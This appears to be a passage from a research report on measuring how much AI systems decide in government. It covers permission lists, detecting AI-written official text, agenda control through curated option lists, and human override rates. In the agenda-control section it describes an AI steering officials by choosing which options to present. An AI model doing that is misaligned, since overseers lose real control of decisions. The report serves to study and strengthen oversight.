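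Merging the two figures would lose most of the information. Suppose a project involves 10 planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, and the averages hold. People make 7 of the planning decisions and 18 of the execution decisions, so AI's combined share is 75%. If AI then makes all 10 planning decisions, its combined share rises only to 82%, even though people no longer decide anything about what the project is for. Counted separately, AI's share of planning rises from 30% to 100%.

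*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI research as a whole. AI might do nearly all of the research while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limits progress. Automating that last activity could have dramatic effects but only slightly change the measured share of automated work.

The coding study also gives a reason not to be alarmed by a high share of execution. Claude took about five actions and wrote 600 words per instruction when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with about twelve actions and 3,200 words when the user seemed to be an expert. Expert sessions also ended in verified success (judged successful, with hard evidence such as passing tests) more than twice as often. The people who best understood what they wanted therefore handed over the most work per instruction. Some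 of this pattern may come from the measurement itself, since the classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely people framed their instructions. Still, it is consistent with the example of the licensing director who steers the policy well and never drafts an order.

The number of actions an AI takes between human instructions is easy to log and is correlated with who makes the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions. But long chains of actions also follow instructions from experts, so an auditor with only the log couldn't tell whether an official knows exactly what to ask for or has stopped asking for anything specific.

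The study's averages probably overstate human control of AI coding as a whole because they exclude non-interactive use, in which nobody types instructions during the work. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. The averages also rely on a model's reading of each transcript, and they cover people who chose to use a coding tool, mostly for their own projects. Their situation differs from that of a civil servant working through a queue.

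In government, the line between ends and means is harder to draw. Suppose a law requires applicants to be "competent", and the drafting system treats three years' experience as enough. That choice determines who gets a licence, so it is in effect a policy, even though it looks like a detail of execution, much like choosing which file to edit. If the auditor classifies it as a means, AI could take over a good deal of policymaking while its measured share of planning stayed at zero. A better test is whether a different choice would have changed who gets what across many cases. By that test, the three-year rule counts as an end, whoever made it.

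### What people bring to AI

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. One of them, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. It found that people delegated consequential tasks, defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of them. This figure is a share of Claude conversations, so it does not directly measure the share of consequential decisions that AI makes. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. People were most likely to bring consequential tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions.

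This figure is a share of AI conversations, but the indicator is a share of consequential decisions, and the two can differ widely. Suppose people in a town make 100,000 consequential decisions in a month and have 1,000 conversations with AI, 550 of them each about one of those decisions. Then 55% of the conversations are consequential, but AI has a part in at most 0.55% of the decisions. Converting one figure to the other requires a count of the decisions people made without AI, which no AI company's records contain.

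People can delegate a task without giving up the decision. The SALT Lab found that in nearly three-quarters of conversations people set the direction while Claude assisted, and that they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. In the remaining conversations, just over a quarter, people did not clearly direct the work. It would be useful to know how many of those were also consequential, because the two headline figures don't determine the overlap. If 55% of conversations were consequential and 25% were undirected, anywhere from zero to 25% could be both.

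The method also adds some uncertainty. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages. Anthropic says the results are sensitive to how a question is worded and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but those chats were more casual than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that had worked well in the test later gave misleading categories. A category like "affects others or is hard to undo" could mislead in this way, because even a minor act such as apologising to a neighbour meets both conditions.

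### Asking the people who decide

If logs can't show who made an important decision, one can ask the people involved. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI research, two of which would work well for a government.

One way to measure this share is to survey staff about high-stakes decisions. At an AI company, these include launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams and releasing a model. For each decision, staff would tick each role AI had played: generating the options that people chose from, supplying analysis, drafting the memo, making recommendations that people adopted with little change, or raising a concern that changed the outcome. They would then rate how crucial AI's involvement was and describe any oversight of it.

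The checklist improves on a single grade because it separates kinds of influence that the levels combine. A minister who picks from four options that an AI wrote and a minister who writes the options and has an AI check the costs might both get a 3, yet AI has agenda control in the first case and probably not in the second. The survey also starts from the decisions that matter most, which avoids most of the weighting problem. A government might make a few hundred decisions a year that clearly belong on the list.

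Chan and colleagues suggest building the questions into existing approval procedures, so that whoever signs off on a training run also fills in the form. A cabinet office could do the same with submissions to ministers. Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, mainly because somebody has to define which decisions count as high-stakes. They also warn that the answers are subjective and that staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations. In government, the person who signs often doesn't know whether AI was used. If an adviser used an AI system to write the options and didn't mention it, the minister will report in good faith that AI had no part. The form would therefore have to reach whoever first drafted the submission.

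Their other metric is a permission list, a record of which actions AI systems may take and what human approval each one needs, if any. For a company, the actions might include changing the code that runs its products, starting a training run or opening sensitive data. The list for the licensing agency could be quite short:

| Action | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Ask an applicant for a missing document | None |
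| Draft an order | None |
| Issue an order | Director |
| Change the score for automatic refusal | Head of policy |

Such lists are much easier to get than survey answers, because an organisation that lets AI agents act has to decide their permissions anyway. They give a lower limit on what AI decides, since a system can settle on its own anything it may do without approval. They also show change. If the approver listed for "issue an order" changes from "director" to "none" from one year's list to the next, the agency has delegated a power on a known date, and a legislator can ask who agreed to it.

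The weakness, as Chan and colleagues say, is that written permissions may not match practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely, and approval may be perfunctory, so a list can look safe in an agency where AI decides everything. The list and the survey are more useful together. If a person must approve each order under the list, but the survey shows that people adopt nearly all AI recommendations unchanged, an auditor knows which approvals to test.

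Chan and colleagues also note that a permission list doesn't account for reliability, so a long list of unsupervised actions may reflect a system that rarely goes wrong. This matters more for safety than for detecting AI rule, since a very reliable system that nobody can redirect would still be ruling. Both metrics reveal information that organisations prefer to keep private. For the survey, the suggestion is that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Governments reporting on themselves would have less excuse for secrecy outside defence and intelligence.

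### Why public registers don't supply the share

Some governments already publish lists of the AI they use, which are the obvious place to look for a national figure. In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI use cases. In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for describing the algorithmic tools they use.

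Both are lists of systems or uses of systems, so a tool that helps a dozen analysts search old reports adds as much to the total as one that scores every benefit claim in the country. If a department replaced twenty small tools with a single large system that handled all its casework, the total would fall by nineteen while AI's share of the decisions rose, perhaps by a great deal. The total can also rise just because an agency has become more diligent about reporting its transcription software.

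On the British form, the body using a tool describes how it fits into the decision process and what human review its output gets. These descriptions are useful to someone investigating a particular tool, but they can't be added up across tools. Registers also omit the decisions that officials make without AI, so even a perfect register could not show whether AI handles 2% or 80% of a ministry's decisions.

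Three extra numbers for each entry would largely fix this: how many decisions the system contributed to last year, how many decisions of that kind the body made in total, and how many took effect without a person changing anything. Many agencies must already have the first two in their case-management systems. With them, the register could show that AI had a part in, say, 40,000 of 50,000 licensing decisions, and an auditor could begin to debate the weights.

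## AI's influence over drafts and the options put to officials

An AI system can govern by selecting the options that officials choose from, even if it makes none of the final decisions. Suppose the director of a licensing agency wants new rules, asks an AI system for a shortlist of three policies, studies all three and picks one. A count of decisions made by AI would exclude this one, even though the shortlist may have affected the result more than the director's choice did.

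Suppose there are ten possible policies, and the AI can predict how the director would rank them. It can get the director's sixth choice adopted by listing it beside two policies the director likes less. It could get any of the ten adopted this way except the director's bottom two. The method fails if the director thinks of a missing policy and asks for it, so agenda control depends on which options officials would think of unaided. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest way for AI to erode human agency, because officials wouldn't know about the options the AI left out.

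Bachrach and Baratz described the human version of this influence in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They criticised fellow political scientists for looking for power only in visible decisions and missing what they called nondecision-making, in which powerful people confine decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. According to a summary in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective* (2016), the result can be the appearance of democratic debate inside an elitist structure.

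Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that nobody had turned the idea of nondecisions into a useful analytic tool, and that it confused covert control with a general bias in the system. The objection applies to AI as well. A policy might be missing from the director's shortlist because the supplier told the system to avoid it, because the system favours conventional answers, or because it is a bad policy. The definition of AI rule doesn't require intent, so an auditor can treat deliberate and accidental omissions alike, but still has to exclude policies that were left out because they were bad. So far, researchers have mostly measured how much official text AI writes, which is easier.

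### Estimating the AI share of a body of text

It is hard to tell whether AI wrote a particular document. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which human judges did little better than chance. Software does better, but when AI text is rare, its false flags can outnumber its correct ones. If AI wrote 500 of 10,000 documents, a detector that catches 80% of AI documents and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag 400 AI documents and 475 human ones.

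The same detector can still give a good estimate of how many documents AI wrote, without identifying which ones. It flagged 8.75% of the documents. It would have flagged 5% if AI had written none of them and 80% if AI had written them all. The observed rate is one twentieth of the way from 5% to 80%, so AI wrote about 5% of the documents.

Researchers can skip the detector and apply this reasoning directly to words. They treat a body of text as a mixture of human and AI writing. If $\alpha$ is the AI share, $p$ is how often a word turns up in human documents and $r$ is how often it turns up in AI documents, then the word's frequency in the whole collection is

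$$q=(1-\alpha)p+\alpha r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac{q-p}{r-p}.$$

One word gives a shaky answer, so a fuller version uses many. If $P(x_i)$ is the probability that a person would produce the wording of sentence $x_i$, and $Q(x_i)$ is the probability that an AI would, the estimate is the $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most likely:

$$\hat\alpha=\arg\max_\alpha\sum_i\log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big].$$

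Errors in $p$ and $r$ don't cancel out however large the collection is, unlike random errors about single sentences, which largely cancel out over thousands of them. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives an example with the word "these". The word appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, while extrapolating the trend from before chatbots gives 33%. If 60% of AI-assisted abstracts contained the word, AI helped with 63% of all the abstracts, but if 80% did, the figure falls to 36%.

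To estimate $r$, the share of AI-assisted documents that contain a marker word, researchers usually ask an AI to write sample texts, so the result depends on which AI they use and what they ask for. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies that estimated the AI share of the same computer science abstracts at 35% and 18%. Their own method doesn't need sample texts. It uses sets of marker words so large that nearly every AI-assisted document should contain at least one, which puts $r$ close to 1. In simulations, its estimates were within two percentage points of the true AI share.

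It still needs a value for $p$, which gets less certain every year because some people pick up phrases from AI and others drop words that might make them look like AI users. But governments have large archives from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so an auditor can measure how a ministry's staff used to write.

### What researchers have found in official documents

The best-known estimates of the share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially modified come from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed texts published between January 2022 and September 2024. In United Nations press releases, the estimated share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 10.1% that summer and 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. In company press releases distributed through Newswire, it reached about 24%.

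Liang and colleagues also tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share, and it slightly overestimated that share. It gave 2.5% for UN releases that contained no AI text, and 13.1% when the true share was 10%. Adjusted for this overestimate, the UN figures suggest a rise from about 0.5% to between 10% and 11%. But the method can't reliably detect AI text that people have heavily edited, which the tests didn't cover, so Liang and colleagues say their results can be read as a lower bound. The slower growth they found in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because text from newer models may have been harder to detect.

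A press release announces a decision after somebody has made it. Parliamentary papers are a little closer to the decisions themselves. Suvanto and colleagues trained a detector for written statements to the British parliament and another for motions in the Swedish one, then ran them on texts up to April 2026:

| Texts flagged as AI-generated | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| British statements, judged whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
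| British statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, judged whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The texts flagged from before ChatGPT are almost certainly all false alarms, so their rate can be used to correct the later figures. If the false alarm rate hasn't changed, AI was used in at least 13% of the recent British statements and 8.5% of the Swedish motions. The Swedish sample leaves out motions under 2,000 characters, which made up more than half of those submitted in the period. A search for words such as "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" found no text in either country that disclosed AI use.

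For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the US Congressional Record through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and found that AI had generated 25% of the documents submitted in the most recent three months. AI had largely written 26% of "extensions of remarks", where members put congratulations and commentary, but only about 3% of floor speeches. Decker also ran every bill through the detector but gives no AI share for them. He had another AI model score the politics of the texts, and found that AI-written speeches were more socially progressive, by about 30% of the gap between the parties, after allowing for the member's ideology. Substantive bills showed no such effect. These results suggest that AI has so far changed the style of Congress more than its laws, but this is an early analysis on a blog, and Decker has already withdrawn one of its other results.

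There appear to be no comparable estimates for regulations or court rulings. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports signs of AI authorship on about 1% of American government web pages, compared with about 10% of .com pages. But the government sample for January 2026 had only 669 pages, so the 1% figure is based on about five pages. Many web pages are also older than ChatGPT.

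The nearest evidence for the courts is a survey of federal judges, reported in LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Only 112 of the 502 judges approached replied, and more than 60% of those had used AI in their judicial work. Judges and their staff used it most often for legal research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). A system that finds the precedents influences which arguments the judge considers, even if the judge writes every word of the ruling. No analysis of the rulings' wording would detect this form of agenda control.

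Estimates of AI use also depend on how much of a document is measured, and which part. By the end of 2025, 89% of the biomedical papers that Holzwarth and colleagues studied showed signs of AI help somewhere in the text. When they compared passages of equal length, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. An estimate for regulations would likewise need to separate the preamble, which gives the agency's reasons, from the text that becomes law.

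### AI in American rulemaking

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. At a demonstration in December, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. According to meeting notes, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said, "We want good enough." He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

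The 80% to 90% figure is a sales claim that one attendee remembered, so it is evidence only of the department's ambitions, not of its practice. The sample proposal that the presenter had Gemini write apparently lacked the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading anything, and one called it marketing.

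The Department of Education is also experimenting with AI-assisted drafting, as McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* A leaked presentation from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, also described by ProPublica, went further. It proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, with attorneys editing documents the software drafted.

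Whether this amounts to agenda control depends on when officials bring in the AI. If they have already chosen a policy and ask Gemini to write the preamble, AI could write 90% of the words and have almost no influence over the rule. If they type in a topic and ask for a proposal, as the presenter did, the AI sets the starting point. One employee understood the presenter to be envisioning that staff would proofread what the machine produced. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, which leaves fewer people who might notice that a better option was missing.

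The dispute over disclosure arises because outsiders can't tell which of these is happening. The administrative lawyer Bridget Dooling explains the problem in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). To challenge a rule because an agency misused AI, a person has to know that the agency used it. But agencies don't acknowledge AI use in specific rules, and AI text can pass undetected. Courts also generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly, which makes AI use even harder to discover.

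Dooling acknowledges that the public has never known who writes regulations and that outside interests sometimes supply the language. But she thinks this secrecy was tolerable only while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI destroys it. She accepts that AI can legitimately help with a rule, provided people make the policy decisions.

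Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn agency actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). That risk could make agencies more careful with AI, or only less open about using it. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, worries that AI will give agencies better-looking justifications without improving their decisions. If that happens, a well-argued preamble will become weaker evidence that anyone at the agency thought the policy through.

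Parliaments have similar guidance, but none of the guidelines Suvanto and colleagues reviewed is binding. They note that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version. The European Union's transparency rules took effect in August 2026 and exempt AI used solely for editing, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026).

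An auditor would learn little from a label that says only "AI-assisted", because once most documents carry it, the auditor can't use it to tell whether the AI corrected punctuation or came up with the policy. It would be more useful for agencies to keep the instructions they gave the AI, its first draft and any options it proposed, and to let auditors see them.

### How much of a draft survives

An auditor could use those records to measure draft survival, the share of an AI's draft that reaches the final text. The simple way is to count words. If 900 words of a 1,000-word draft appear in the final rule, survival is 90%.

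The share of an AI draft's words that survive editing can understate or overstate the AI's influence on policy. Suppose a licensing agency's AI drafts a 1,000-word rule that requires three years' experience. If an official rewrites 600 words to sound friendlier but keeps the three-year requirement, only 40% of the AI's words survive, but the policy hasn't changed. If the official instead changes only "three" to "five", 99.9% of the words survive, but thousands of applicants may no longer qualify.

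Something like the first case may be happening in Congress. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* cites an unnamed adviser, quoted by Politico, who said the office now spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would need to write it from scratch. Heavy repairs would give those bills a low survival score. But the lawyers may be rewording a policy that an AI suggested, which the score can't detect.

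Counting choices is a better way to measure the AI's influence over a rule. An auditor could list everything the rule settles, such as who qualifies, what evidence they need, how long the agency has to reply and who is exempt, and then check each item against the AI's draft. Suppose 19 of 20 choices match the draft, but officials had specified 12 of the 20 in their instructions. The AI made the other eight choices, and seven of those survived, so it settled 35% of the rule. The 95% match rate mostly measures how well it followed instructions.

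Counting choices takes judgment, and some choices will matter far more than others, so the auditor again has to decide how to weight them. The count can also miss what the draft leaves out. If the AI never mentions an exemption for small firms and nobody adds one, that omission carries into the final rule without being counted. The auditor can catch some omissions by building the list of choices from older rules on similar subjects. Older rules also provide a baseline by showing how much of a junior official's draft survived before AI.

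### Rankings and rival lists

When an AI ranks the options it offers, an auditor can count how often officials choose the one it ranked first. With four options, picking at random would give 25%. If officials choose it 70% of the time, they might be deferring to the AI, or the AI might be good at finding the option they would have liked best anyway.

An experiment can measure how much the AI's ranking influences officials. For a random half of the decisions, the agency hides the ranking and shuffles the options. If officials choose the AI's top choice 70% of the time with the ranking and 55% without it, the ranking changes about 15% of decisions. The experiment needs many decisions, because with only 100 in each half the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2% to 28%. Hiding the ranking also won't help much if the AI describes its top choice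 more favourably than the rest. An effect of zero would be only partly reassuring, since the AI would still have chosen which options to list.

To test the AI's list of options, a separate team could draw up its own list for the same problem without AI. Someone else would merge the two lists, remove duplicates and give the result to the officials without saying where each option came from. The indicator would be how often officials choose an option that was missing from the AI's list. If they do so in 10 of 40 trials, relying on the AI alone would have kept their preferred option from them a quarter of the time, unless they had thought of it themselves. The trials could also show that the AI is widening officials' choice, if they often choose options that only the AI found.

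An auditor learns less from comparing the lists without the officials' choices. Suppose the AI and a human team each list five options, and three appear on both lists. Two human teams might also share only three, so the auditor needs a second human team for comparison. The auditor can also use the overlap to estimate roughly how many options both lists missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the lists are independent and every option is equally easy to find, the total number of options is about $5\times5/3\approx8.3$. The lists contain seven different options between them, so perhaps one more is missing. Neither assumption is likely to hold, and the estimate leaves out any option that everyone regards as unthinkable.

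Having staff write a rival list of options without AI takes a lot of work, so an agency would probably do it only for a sample of major decisions. The comparison also becomes less informative as staff grow used to AI, because a team that has spent years reading AI-written options may reproduce them from memory. The two lists would then agree because the AI had shaped both. Boudreaux lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An agency could ask officials to do the same and file the notes, which would take less work than a rival list, although a busy official may write down only the obvious.

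All these measures start after somebody has asked for options, so they miss the issues that nobody raises, which were Bachrach and Baratz's concern. An auditor could compare the topics an agency works on with those in the complaints and comments it receives, but AI is changing that evidence too, though unevenly. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who go to court without a lawyer, found signs of AI text in more than 18% of a sample of federal complaints from 2026, up from almost none before chatbots. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* found that people had written 131 of 144 comments to the Federal Communications Commission without AI. An AI-written complaint can still describe a real grievance, and the auditor should count it. But if thousands of people ask the same few models what is worth complaining about, their complaints will no longer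 be an independent check on the agenda.

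## How often human approvers overturn AI decisions

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that human approvers reject or materially change. It is an obvious indicator because an approver who never overrides the AI may have stopped making decisions, and many offices could calculate it from logs they already keep. It is harder to interpret, because an office where people firmly control the AI can report the same rate as one where they have given up control.

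### What counts as an override

Suppose a licensing agency's AI drafts 10,000 orders in a year. The director refuses to sign 50, changes the outcome or a condition in another 150, and rewords 1,800 without affecting what the applicant gets. Applicants then win 100 appeals against orders the director had left alone. The agency could report any of these rates:

| What the auditor counts | Overrides | Rate |
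|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 50 | 0.5% |
| Refusals and material changes | 200 | 2% |
| Refusals, material changes and successful appeals | 300 | 3% |
| Refusals and edits of any kind | 2,000 | 20% |

The 2% figure fits the definition best. Counting every edit would overstate the power of a director who only corrects punctuation. Successful appeals are worth reporting separately, because someone other than the approver made the correction. If anything, they are evidence of what the approver missed, and their number depends on whether applicants know they can appeal.

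The auditor also has to decide whether to divide the number of overturned orders by reviewed orders or by all orders. Suppose the agency lets the AI issue the 8,000 easiest orders without a signature, and the director overturns 190 of the remaining 2,000. The override rate for reviewed orders rises from 2% to 9.5%, although the AI now decides far more alone. Dividing by all 10,000 orders gives 1.9%, which better describes what happened.

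Weighting orders by importance matters here too. If 100 of the 10,000 orders are major, such as closing a large employer, one director might overturn 40 major orders and 160 minor ones, while another overturns no major orders and 200 minor ones. Both have a rate of 2%, but the first seems to let small things go and step in when it matters. Separate rates for major and minor orders would show this difference without requiring agreement on exact weights.

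An official who uses a chatbot to draft an order can ask for a stricter version, then a shorter one, and sign the third draft unchanged. A log that compares only the final draft with the signed order would record no override, even though the official rejected two earlier drafts. To detect the changes, the agency would have to keep the first draft and compare the signed order with that.

### Two offices where staff rarely changed the result

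Some of the clearest real-world figures come from tools much simpler than current AI. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how it worked. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest while interviewing the person. The software then added up the scores and proposed a profile. About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and nobody could appeal.

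Counsellors could change the profile, but early ministry data show that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The rate stayed below 4% for as long as the system ran. Changing a profile took effort because the counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. Counsellors also had little time to consider each case, with an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014 and an average interview of 5.2 minutes that December.

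GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and 44% of staff told an official evaluation that the tool was useless in their everyday work.

Counsellors could also influence the result by choosing the answers, which never appeared in the override count. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and homelessness wasn't among them. Some counsellors picked the nearest thing, such as "too much competition". Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automated score. A later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that staff who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it and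 worked around it without openly correcting it. The 0.58% therefore understates how much counsellors affected the outcomes, though their influence didn't always benefit the jobseeker.

Ministry officials also exercised control by tuning the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle profile, a target they later raised to 70%. Counsellors' low override rate was partly a sign that the ministry had taken power from them, but an auditor who looked only at the counsellors' decisions would have mistaken it for a sign of rule by software.

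Spain's figure is less extreme, but more is at stake. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. The estimate affects how much protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditing organisation Eticas, reports that police leave the score unchanged 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study, though officials were still giving about the same number a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure also predates the new assessment protocol set up by Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from Spain's interior ministry.

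The share of officials who have ever overturned a decision is a poor substitute for the share of decisions they overturn. In Poland, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, yet more than 99% of profiles went unchanged. Both figures can be true because, with 234 people per counsellor, a change rate of 0.58% averages one or two changes per counsellor. Eticas gives 95% in one place as the share of scores left unaltered and in another as the share of officers who choose not to alter the score, which would be very different findings.

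To judge whether the Spanish officers were wrong to accept so many scores, one would need to know how often they had information that should have changed a score, and how often they used it. The Star's article cites a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom the system had scored as being at negligible or low risk. That is disturbing, but it doesn't give the error rate, because the review covered only women who were killed. A low score can also be a reasonable forecast even when a killing follows. About 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk later reported further harm, so the categories do separate women by risk to some extent.

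### Why the same rate can mean opposite things

Approvers overturn two kinds of output, wrong ones and right ones. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that approvers notice and stop), and $m$ the share of right outputs that approvers overturn by mistake. The override rate is then

$$r = ec+(1-e)m.$$

An auditor who knows only $r$ has one equation with three unknowns. In the table, three directors each receive 10,000 drafts and overturn about 200 of them:

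| Director | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts missed | Right drafts overturned | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive ($e$ = 2%, $c$ = 90%, $m$ = 0.2%) | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Inattentive ($e$ = 10%, $c$ = 11%, $m$ = 1%) | 1,000 | 110 | 890 | 90 | 200 |
| Picks at random ($e$ = 10%, $c$ = 2%, $m$ = 2%) | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 180 | 200 |

All three directors have an override rate of 2%. The attentive director lets through 20 bad orders a year, and the inattentive one lets through 890. The director who picks at random would have the same override rate no matter how good the AI was.

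The gap between $c$ and $m$ distinguishes the three directors much better. It is about 90 percentage points for the attentive director, 10 for the inattentive one and zero for the one who picks at random. A large gap means the approver's decision depends on what is in the file.

Trends in the override rate are also ambiguous. If the rate halves over two years, the AI may be making half as many mistakes, or the approvers may be catching half as many. A supplier will prefer the first explanation. A rising rate could come from more vigilant staff or a worse system.

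Approvers can't have corrected more errors than they made overrides, so the share of errors they corrected, $c$, is at most $r/e$. If even 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors openly corrected no more than about 12% of the errors. If 10% of VioGén's scores were wrong, an override rate of 5% means that officers corrected at most half of the errors. An auditor with a believable minimum for the error rate can therefore sometimes show that review is weak, but a high override rate can't show that review is strong, because all the overrides might be mistakes.

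A second team could estimate all three unknowns by deciding a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing what the AI or the approver had done. But errors may be rare. In a sample of 500 files from the attentive director's office, only about ten drafts would be wrong, which is too few to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 70%. This is the main reason to use seeded cases, which are deliberately wrong drafts that a tester slips into the queue.

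The formula also works only if someone can tell which outputs are wrong. That is fairly easy when an order misstates an applicant's age, but much harder when the output is a forecast or a judgment about fairness.

### A fault that tested the screeners

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally showed child protection staff wrong risk scores, creating a test of how they would respond that nobody could ethically have run on purpose. The county's hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. It marked the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Some of the tool's data queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a miscalculated score.

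De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the tool's scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those in which staff had no choice.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation and overrode the other 34%, even though each override needed approval. When the mark resulted from a miscalculation, they overrode 43%. The gap in override rates between wrong and correct marks must be slightly wider than nine percentage points, because the 34% includes the wrong marks.

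Staff did better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases that the tool had scored too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

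This is fairly good evidence that the screeners were using their own judgment, because their override rate changed with the quality of the scores even though they didn't know which ones were faulty. The overall override rate alone couldn't have shown this. But the recalculated score was only the model's proper estimate, which could also be wrong about a child. Most of the miscalculations were also small, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would handle a badly broken tool.

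A screener in this office could trust the score completely and still drop a case, so an override didn't necessarily mean that someone thought the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff had to consider resources and any recent investigation as well as risk. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it had no capacity for more.

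The study also helps separate the tool's influence from agreement with it. Before the tool existed, staff already investigated 58% of the cases that it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%. They would probably have investigated most of those cases without the tool, so its influence is better measured by the net change of 13 points. The Spanish figure of 95% needs a similar baseline. VioGén changes little if officers working without it would have reached the same risk level in 90% of cases, but a great deal if they would have done so in only 60%.

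These screeners overrode their tool much more often than the Polish counsellors did. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that staff could still see the original records, had time to inspect them, and had learned to make the decision before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

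### Judges who overrode often and badly

Deference doesn't always grow with time. A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. An auditor who measured overrides only in the law's first year would have far overestimated the tool's lasting influence.

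A statewide average would also have hidden which judges overrode the tool, in which direction, and whether the overrides fell on the same people each time. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe another study of Kentucky, by Alex Albright, which found that judges in whiter counties complied with the tool more. It also found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

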